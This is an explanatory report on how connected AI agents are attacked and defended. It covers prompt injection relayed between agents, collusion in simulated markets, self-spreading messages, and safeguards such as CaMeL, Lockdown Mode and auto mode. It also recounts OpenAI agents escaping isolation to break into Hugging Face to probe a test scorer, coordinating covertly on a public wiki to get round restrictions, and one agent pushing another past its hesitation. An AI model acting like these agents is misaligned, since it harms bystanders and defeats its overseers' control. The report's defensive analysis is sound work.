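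The first version of *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same malicious command, which would install software that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It found 82.4% of the models vulnerable to attack through other agents, against 41.2% for direct injection. These widely repeated figures suggest that agents are twice as easy to attack through other agents, but they are percentages of models, not of attempts.

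| How the command reached the agent | First version: models that ran it | Later version: models that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in the text given to the agent | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a document the agent retrieved | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| As a request from another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the test with two agents, one agent read a document containing the hidden command and asked the other, which could run commands on the computer, to carry it out. Of the ten models that had refused the direct command, eight ran it when another agent asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the direct command but refused the other agent's request.

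This comparison does not isolate the effect of trust between agents, because the two tests also used different instructions. In the direct test, the researchers asked the model to check whether the text looked malicious before running anything. In the two-agent test, the second agent's standing instructions said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. These instructions alone could have made a model more cautious in the direct test.

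The gap also shrank in the later version, when the researchers tested six variations of the attack on each model. Almost every model ran the command in at least one variation, whether the command arrived directly or from another agent. The original figures are therefore good evidence that agents can pass on harmful requests, but they only weakly support the claim that doing so doubles an attacker's chances.

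An extra agent can block an attack. In one test, Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool meant only for checking a network connection. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the models copied the attacker's extra command into the tool. But when one agent passed the request to a second, the second agent took only the network address it needed and dropped the rest, so the attack failed. It worked again once the researchers gave the second agent a more flexible tool for searching files. What the second agent's tools allow can matter more than who makes the request.

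### Errors that nobody checks

A chain of agents can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the user's agent gives the arrival date as "12/3", meaning 12 March, and the travel agent passes it on. The hotel's agent reads it as 3 December and confirms three nights from "12/3". The user's agent sees that this matches its own request and accepts a room for the wrong month.

Abuadbba and colleagues warn that agents can repeat a small error until it looks like a consensus. For example, three agents may seem to agree only because they have repeated the same ambiguous text. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which one agent extracts the wrong detail and the next assumes it is valid. Both papers argue that this can happen but do not measure how often.

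A chain of agents can be unreliable even if each agent is fairly reliable. If three agents handle a booking, each gets the details right 98% of the time, and none catches another's mistakes, the whole booking is correct in about 94.1% of cases (0.98<sup>3</sup>), and about one booking in 17 contains an error.

Passing on the user's original request in full can reduce this risk, because each agent can check the details for itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, found that some companies already do this when one agent hands a customer's query to another. But passing the full request to another company's agent, such as the hotel's, would also reveal the user's full budget.

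### Markets run by agents

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested customers' agents and businesses' agents in a simulated market. All the models it tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A hotel in such a market could gain more by speeding up its agent than by improving its rooms. Dishonest businesses also manipulated some models into sending them payments, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks in the test.

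Sellers' agents may also keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pricing agents compete in a simulated market. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. If hotels' agents behaved the same way, the Lisbon agent could overpay even if it compared every offer correctly.

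### Moltbook and agents in real use

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents interacting at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread self-copying messages there, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

The researchers also built a local copy of the site, where their automated search failed to produce a message that kept spreading. The agents were more suspicious of social media posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the attack. They achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a script that overwrote the agent's standing instructions. That version relied partly on ordinary malware, so it did not have to persuade each agent to copy the message.

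Posts on Moltbook are poor evidence of what agents do on their own, because people could pose as agents. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI, and that about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents. Even a real agent may post something because its owner told it to. So the attempts on Moltbook show that someone tried to spread such messages, but not that agents came up with the idea.

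Businesses offer little evidence either, because few have connected their agents in ways that would allow these attacks. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was coding, where one agent often divides a task among several others. Personal agents can also affect each other indirectly, through shared calendars and documents. Consumers' agents have started to use companies' services as customers, so contact between strangers' agents may become more common.

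Agents can also cause harm together even when no outsider has infected them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers' tests may miss such behaviour if they mostly examine one agent at a time. Anthropic has acknowledged that its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 5, which looked for harmful or unintended behaviour, included only limited testing of settings with several agents.

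## What harm have connected agents caused so far?

The best-documented harm from AI agents so far has been to third parties, mainly websites and the people who run them. Agents that OpenAI was training or testing caused this harm, not personal assistants. Users of consumer agents have reported unwanted purchases and leaked information, but the public cases are few and small. There is no reliable count of how often criminals succeed with prompt injection.

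### Who suffers, and what they lose

An agent can harm its user, the other party to a deal, a bystander or a whole market. The table gives the strongest evidence for each kind of harm. "Real cases" include damage to outsiders during company tests of the agents.

| Who suffers | Kind of harm | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Money | The agent buys something its user only wanted to find | A few real cases; payments to scam sites in tests |
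| User | Private data, reputation | The agent posts a bank statement where colleagues can read it | A few real cases; theft by injection in tests |
| User | Files or accounts | The agent changes a shop password to one an attacker chose | Mainly tests |
| Other party to a deal | Money | A restaurant holds a table that nobody wants | Real booking mistakes, but no figures for the cost |
| Bystander | Private data, accounts | Agents copy a company's private code and credentials | Real cases |
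| Bystander | Disrupted services | Agents flood a volunteer-run website | Real cases |
| Market | Money | Sellers' agents keep prices above the competitive level | Simulations |
| Market | Reputation | Businesses plant praise of themselves in AI assistants' memories | Real attempts, with unknown effect |

### Losses among people who use agents

In October 2026, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA described two cases in some detail. An entrepreneur's agent confused the names of two chats and posted a bank statement to the whole company's Slack, revealing all the entrepreneur's spending. Another user wanted help finding a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. Her agent ordered one with money from the refund, skipping the usual confirmation step. Other agents made mistaken restaurant bookings or mixed up the guest lists for children's parties.

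These accounts are secondhand and don't name the products involved, so it is unclear whether the model, the surrounding software or the user's settings caused each mistake. None of the incidents involved an attacker. A spending limit might not have prevented the swimsuit purchase, because the agent should not have bought anything.

There are probably many more cases than have been publicly reported. Users may not notice a loss, as with the Lisbon hotel that charged 36 euros too much even though every signature was valid. Those who do notice may just return the item. If a million people each let an agent make two purchases a month, and one purchase in 1,000 is unwanted, there would be 2,000 unwanted purchases a month. Users would return most of these without the cases reaching the news.

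The companies that run agents have the best records, but they often decide for themselves what to publish. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as saying that American transparency laws would not have covered even that much larger incident.

Some public stories may also exaggerate what agents do on their own. Wikipedia's volunteers banned one person's agent, which then wrote about the experience. Its owner later admitted that he "might have suggested" this, according to Gizmodo.

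### Criminals and prompt injection

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to target AI agents. This suggests interest has grown since November 2025, when OpenAI reported that few attackers seemed to have adopted the technique.

It is not known how much of this has succeeded. A tool that has been developed may not work, and researchers' demonstrations such as EchoLeak show that an attack is possible without showing that criminals have used it. Microsoft found real attempts to plant memories in AI assistants, but they came from businesses promoting themselves.

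A successful injection is also hard to prove. Investigators need the planted text, which the attacker may have deleted, and a record of what the agent read, which the agent's provider may hold. A victim who has only a card statement can't tell an attack from the agent's own mistake.

In *ScamWorld*, agents paid scam sites, which suggests that criminals may not need injection to make money from agents. If this happened to a real user, the bank might record it as ordinary online fraud, with no sign that an agent had made the payment.

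### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they set up themselves. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

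The OpenAI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also obtained credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed limited internal data. At OpenAI, they had already caused an outage in an internal software service on 4 July, and they later gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

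The agents were trying to pass the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR believes that unintended flaws in the test made some tasks impossible.

Most agents had already found a way to produce the hidden code by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI considers the search for solutions a more important motive than METR does, but agrees that worries about scoring led many agents to continue. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents feared, so the attack did not improve their scores.

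Some agents recognised that they were overstepping. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but still saw it as a way to reach its goal. A second paused because the task did not cover harming real systems, and another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about the damage they caused. The investigators inferred motives from what the agents wrote while reasoning. To read more than a thousand very long records, they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. METR stands by its conclusions and says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to them.

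OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, after an alert on 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to it until 20 July.

These agents were not personal assistants sent by a customer, and they ran without the safeguards and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates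 that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

### Thousands of edits to a German wiki

Between May and early July 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German programming site that anyone can edit, as a message board. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes them as agents in training that were working on a web-research test. They were not working for users. OpenAI had given them limited web access, so unlike the Hugging Face attackers, they did not have to break out of an offline environment.

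The agents' messages suggest that each task had a time limit and that they left answers for each other to save time. They also shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting their pages, one agent set up a backup page to preserve the messages.

Reported edit counts range from 15,000 to 18,000, partly because sources counted different things. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers who uncovered the activity found about 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Agents made roughly 13,000 of the edits in one week in June, more than one a minute.

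The agents mainly harmed the German wiki's volunteers. A moderator first cleaned up the agents' posts on 2 June, two weeks before the busiest period. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that moderators spent part of June deleting pages while agents kept writing new ones. There is no sign that the agents stole private data from the wiki.

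Outside researchers worked out in late August that the posts came from AI agents. Stanciuc infers from the delay that OpenAI's monitoring had missed the activity. But Nolan reports that the researchers also found the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that someone at the company had noticed by late June.

OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. By then, the volunteers had been cleaning up for weeks without knowing who was responsible. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to behaviour it had already disclosed. It also said that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such incidents and that it was working on one.

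### More sites, mostly with less damage

Researchers soon found traces of OpenAI's agents on other websites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, where agents worked together on a task about Iowa cancer statistics.

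Agents also used other people's access keys, which they had found exposed online, to collect crime statistics from an FBI website. The statistics were already public, but the agents' requests put one person's key into a log at Vanderbilt University that anyone could read, which could have let others use the key.

In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) describes unapproved edits and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all the edits were tests on pages general readers don't normally see, and that the foundation found no evidence of compromised systems or data.

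The more serious possible harm was to Wikimedia's Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search a large public database. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage. The Wikimedia Foundation has not established that the agents caused it, so the evidence that agents caused disruption is weaker here than in the German wiki case.

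These discoveries also show that the public record depends on what outsiders can search. A wiki keeps a visible history of its edits, so outsiders could search for agents' messages months later, but they can't search private inboxes or shopping accounts. The record may therefore overstate how common harm to public websites is relative to harm to users.

### Do agents stay within what their users asked for?

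The most relevant test for personal agents is OpenAI's experiment with dots whose permissions changed between tasks. Moderate overstepping occurred in 8.6% of runs when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten.

If every task in between added the same risk, doubling their number would raise the rate from 8.6% to:

1 − (1 − 0.086)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 16.5%

The measured rate was somewhat higher. Agents may become more likely to overstep as a chain grows, perhaps because they have more old information and outdated permissions to confuse, but the difference could also be due to chance.

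A user whose agent worked through one of the longer chains every week could expect about ten moderate oversteps a year (52 × 0.197). Ordinary work may produce fewer, since OpenAI designed the test around changing permissions. The harm from a moderate overstep, such as carrying information into an unrelated task, depends on the information. Mentioning a flight time in the wrong chat may not matter, but posting a bank statement could be embarrassing or worse.

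Training can also encourage overstepping. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model, it found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence of when an agent might overstep. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they kept going instead of reporting failure. The incident is poor evidence of how often a personal agent will misbehave, because its agents had a hacking task and fewer safeguards, and those that drove the attack used unusually large amounts of computation for reasoning.

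A personal agent can get an impossible task too. Suppose the Lisbon user asks for a hotel room for 410 euros on a weekend when every room costs more. A good agent would report that it had found nothing, but one that prioritizes finishing the task might book a room in the wrong town, use the user's loyalty points without asking, or cancel a dinner reservation to free up money.

A connected agent could take any of these actions without breaking into anything, because it already has its user's logins and permission to use them. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, had to get past several security barriers to do serious damage. The entrepreneur's agent could already read the bank statement and post to Slack, so mistaking one chat for another was enough to cause harm.

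## Which protections work, and what do they cost the user?

Current safeguards can stop nearly all the attacks that developers test them on. In Anthropic's browser tests, a set of automatic checks called auto mode cut successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%. But such checks can still miss an attack. Protections that work even when an attacker has deceived the model restrict what the agent can do, which makes the agent less useful.

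Developers can train the model, filter what it reads, limit what it can reach and check what it does. Users can also approve its actions.

### Training the model to resist

Developers train models on prompt injection attacks so that they learn to ignore instructions in outside text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for a browser agent. OpenAI trained another model to write attacks, and that model could test each attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before using it. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that had worked. In one of these attacks, the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter.

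OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before outside attackers do, because outside attackers can't read the agent's full reasoning. It doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely, and compares it to scams that keep changing.

Training can make a model much more resistant to attacks. Without added safeguards, attacks in Anthropic's browser tests succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against the newer Opus 5. However, resistance in one kind of work may not carry over to another. Claude Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models on Gray Swan's early-2026 benchmark, yet 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against it.

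Training adds no prompts or delays for the user, but it may make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in a security test. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks, so it may refuse less in ordinary use.

### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter scans outside text before the model reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes filters called probes, which check the result of each tool call. If a hotel review looks like an injection attempt, the probe adds a warning but leaves the review in place, so a false alarm doesn't hide it from the agent.

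The benefit depends on the filter and the task. In July 2026, Anthropic tested its probes without the rest of auto mode. For Opus 4.8, they reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% when the model operated a computer through the screen. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that an older set of safeguards had lowered that share for Opus 4.5 in a browser only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while a newer set lowered it to 1.4%.

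A simpler method is to strengthen the agent's standing instructions. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested this on banking tasks with one model, DeepSeek-chat. The attack success rate fell from 4.3% to 1.9%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

Detection methods place little burden on the user, but an attacker can get around them by making a request look legitimate, as the EchoLeak email did. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers not to rely on detection alone.

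### Giving the agent less access

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. To book the Lisbon hotel, an agent might need the dates, one booking site and permission to spend up to 410 euros. It wouldn't need access to the user's inbox. If a review then tricked the agent into searching old emails for a passport scan, the software would block the search.

It is hard to predict what a task will need. *The Same Zero* also tested a tool filter, which leaves the agent only the tools that seem relevant to its task. With the filter, none of 576 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 25.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.6% without it. A more accurate filter might let the agent complete more of them. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which limits delegated authority outside the model, reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

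Developers can also grant access when a step requires it and remove it immediately afterwards. This suits a one-off task, such as booking a hotel, better than a recurring one. An agent that updates the calendar from the inbox every morning needs access to both accounts each time, so the user must either leave the access open or keep renewing it.

Even narrow access doesn't ensure that an agent uses it properly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent may take with it. For example, an agent allowed to email a hotel about an early arrival could use the same permission to send a bank statement.

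### Meta's rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a way to decide when an agent can work unsupervised. Within one session, such an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted content.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers actions such as deleting a calendar or making a purchase.

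One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and uses private information to make bookings. To follow the rule, its developer has a person confirm every reservation and payment. The assistant can open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, because any address it built itself could contain private data.

Memory could weaken the rule because the rule applies to one session at a time. An agent might store a false memory while browsing without access to private data. In a later session, the same agent could retrieve that memory when it has access to the inbox and can send mail. Both sessions would follow the rule if the developer treated memory as trusted.

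Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking and that some background tasks don't fit the rule. The rule also doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, such as booking the wrong month.

### Planning before reading: CaMeL

The CaMeL design lets an agent use untrusted content without letting it add new actions. As Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, the design divides the work between two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. The reader extracts information from outside content but cannot call tools. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that breaks a security rule.

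The Lisbon hotel booking could work like this:

1. The user asks for the best-reviewed room from 12 to 15 March for up to 410 euros. The planner writes a program that finds rooms, removes those over the limit, rates the reviews and books the room with the highest rating.
2. The interpreter runs the search. It stores the results where the planner can't see them.
3. The reader goes through the reviews, including one that tells booking assistants to send a passport scan to a stranger. The program asks the reader only for a rating.
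4. The interpreter compares the ratings and selects a room for 372 euros.
5. Before booking, the interpreter checks the security rules, such as one that allows the guest's details to go only to the chosen booking site.

The program has no step that searches the inbox or sends an email, and the review can't add one, so the theft fails even if the review completely fools the reader.

The user could still get the wrong room. If the hotel falsely claims that its cheaper room is closed, the reader may mark it as unavailable, and the program may then book the 408-euro room. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, meaning that outside content influences which planned path the agent follows.

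CaMeL makes agents less useful because the planner has to write the program before seeing any results. If a form is unexpected or a price is missing, the plan can fail, whereas an ordinary agent would revise it. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, success rates with CaMeL fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

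The full design may limit users more, since Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off its rules about where data may go. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that with these rules on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks, about half as many as a rival design. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Both papers promote competing designs, and the SecureClaw test used an adapted version of CaMeL, so a neutral test might be more favourable to CaMeL.

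CaMeL can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill et al. asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The main agent included the instruction in a message to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. The third agent then sent the applicants' data to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

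Sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels fixed this. In a larger test, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. With the separate channels added, none of 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The channels lowered scores on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. The agents have to support the new channels, which is easier to arrange within one company than between a traveller's agent and a hotel's.

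### Making it harder to send data out

Willison (2026) argues that the way to prevent data theft with the least loss of function is usually to restrict how an agent can send information out. The agent can still read private files and outside pages.

ChatGPT checks links to stop private data from leaking through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses that a separate index has already found on the public web. The index has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain their secrets. For other addresses, ChatGPT looks for a different site or shows the user a warning.

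OpenAI checks a link's full address because a list of trusted sites wouldn't be enough. A trusted site may redirect visitors to another one, and a short list would also cause many needless warnings. The link check can cause needless warnings too, because a booking site may create a new address for a search with particular dates, and that address may not be in the index. The check also doesn't establish whether a page is fraudulent, so a fake hotel's page can pass if its web address is public.

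Lockdown Mode is much stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. The mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so the agent sends no live requests to outside sites. It also turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and file downloads. On personal accounts, it blocks shopping agents and many actions in connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

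For the Lisbon trip, ChatGPT could still suggest hotels, perhaps with outdated prices, but the user would have to make the booking. OpenAI says most people don't need the mode. It is more useful for someone discussing confidential documents than for someone who wants an agent to shop. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which makes the restrictions easier to accept but leaves that chat without the protection.

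Willison sees an advantage in restrictions that don't depend on a language model, because an attacker can't override them with persuasive text. But the software that enforces them can have flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found a weakness in another ChatGPT feature that let data out even with Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026, before the details became public in November. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, Check Point advised organisations to examine connectors and other surrounding software as well as the model.

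### Checking each action automatically

Auto mode combines Anthropic's probes with a second check that examines actions before the agent takes them. This check uses a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the hotel review that may have deceived the agent, or the agent's reasons for trying to send a passport scan, which makes it harder for either to influence the decision.

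The check clears most actions in a fast first pass, then examines the flagged ones more carefully. If it blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

In an early evaluation, Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' coding sessions, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions a day, all of them checked, would be wrongly blocked a little less than once a day.

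The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A similar check might treat "sort out the hotel" as permission to cancel a non-refundable booking.

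Anthropic later improved auto mode with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked it with artificial examples. The miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%.

The browser tests measured how well the probes and the action check work together. Professional testers supplied the attacks, with 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios.

| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode | Scenarios with a success, without safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with auto mode |
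|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 | 0 |

These results are for models that reasoned at length before acting. They overstate what a user gains by switching auto mode on, because Claude Cowork, the product tested, always uses the probes, and Anthropic turned them off for this test to measure the models without safeguards.

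The choice of model still matters when a good check is in place. In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, OpenAI's automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, even without added safeguards. The test left out both companies' own browser integrations, and OpenAI has since updated its review, so the current gap may be different.

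Automatic checks require extra computation, though Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for it in August 2026. The checks also save people time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

Developers can also ask the agent to reconsider. *SEAM* (2026) replayed bookings up to the last page and asked the agent whether to submit or stop. This reduced harmful bookings by 5 to 12 percentage points and ordinary bookings by less than 3 points. It worked best when the relevant fact was on the final page, and made almost no difference when the agent had read the fact in an email several steps earlier. The Lisbon agent might therefore catch a wrong date on the booking page but overlook a condition in the user's original message.

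### What does a result of zero prove?

Opus 5 with auto mode withstood all 1,290 attempts in the browser tests, but its true attack success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the *n* attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the true success rate were 0.23%, 1,290 attempts would still produce zero successes about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore can't rule out rates up to about 0.23%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

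However, the attempts were not independent, because each scenario had ten of them. Counting the 129 scenarios instead gives an upper limit of about 2.3%, so roughly one in 43 new scenarios could still be open to attack, even if they were just like those in the test.

Real attackers may also use methods that the test didn't include, and the test can't reveal weaknesses to those methods. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without CaMeL. But on Gray Swan's early-2026 benchmark, Anthropic reported a 20.8% chance of a successful attack on the same model within 15 attempts.

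*The Same Zero* argues that identical results can support different guarantees. Auto mode's models and checks stopped every attack in a particular set, but better-worded attacks might get past them. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL either, and its design gives further support for that result because outside text can't add a step to the planner's program, however persuasive it is. That guarantee covers only the agent's choice of actions, and it holds only if the software works correctly and no outside text reaches the planner.

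### Do people catch what an agent gets wrong?

Users have information that an automatic check may lack, such as which meeting they can't miss. But their approval helps only if they pay attention to what they approve.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept nearly every request it makes. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in its early article on auto mode and 97% in August 2026. A careful user should also accept 97 of 100 requests if 97 are harmless, so these figures alone don't show that people are careless.

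Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, most of which its testers approved, is better evidence. Having both the testers and auto mode review each command would have blocked few more than auto mode alone. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed, which would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Many people avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive coding sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved automatic approval of this kind. In 31 reports, a prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. A user can read such a prompt carefully and still not know which files the agent will change.

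Developers may mistake repeated approval for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. An agent that asks for broader permissions because a user has approved many requests could be taking advantage of that fatigue.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on an automatic check, and a third set rules in advance for when the agent could act, had to ask or must never act.

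People who had to review every action blocked roughly 60% of the unwanted ones and the automatic check blocked about 54%, so the two performed similarly, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. They also had only 18 decisions to make. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, in some cases after 50 or more ordinary ones, which is probably closer to what people see over months of using a reliable agent.

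### Would asking less often help?

Yan's results suggest that asking only about important actions isn't enough to remedy fatigue. People in the group with rules could set them for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most had chosen "ask" as their rule, then approved the action when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133.

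Setting the rules also took time, so the group did not reliably spend less time supervising overall. A firm rule such as "never delete email" would have settled some decisions in advance, but would also have blocked deletions the user wanted.

Anthropic's users reject whole plans far more often than single actions. But they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they notice more attacks when reviewing plans.

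The timing of a question matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and corrected their mistakes. Checks at well-chosen points during a task reduced the total time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. For the Lisbon trip, if the user confirms the dates before the agent compares hotels, the agent could avoid repeating the whole search. The study measured how quickly people could correct ordinary errors, so it offers little evidence about deliberate attacks.

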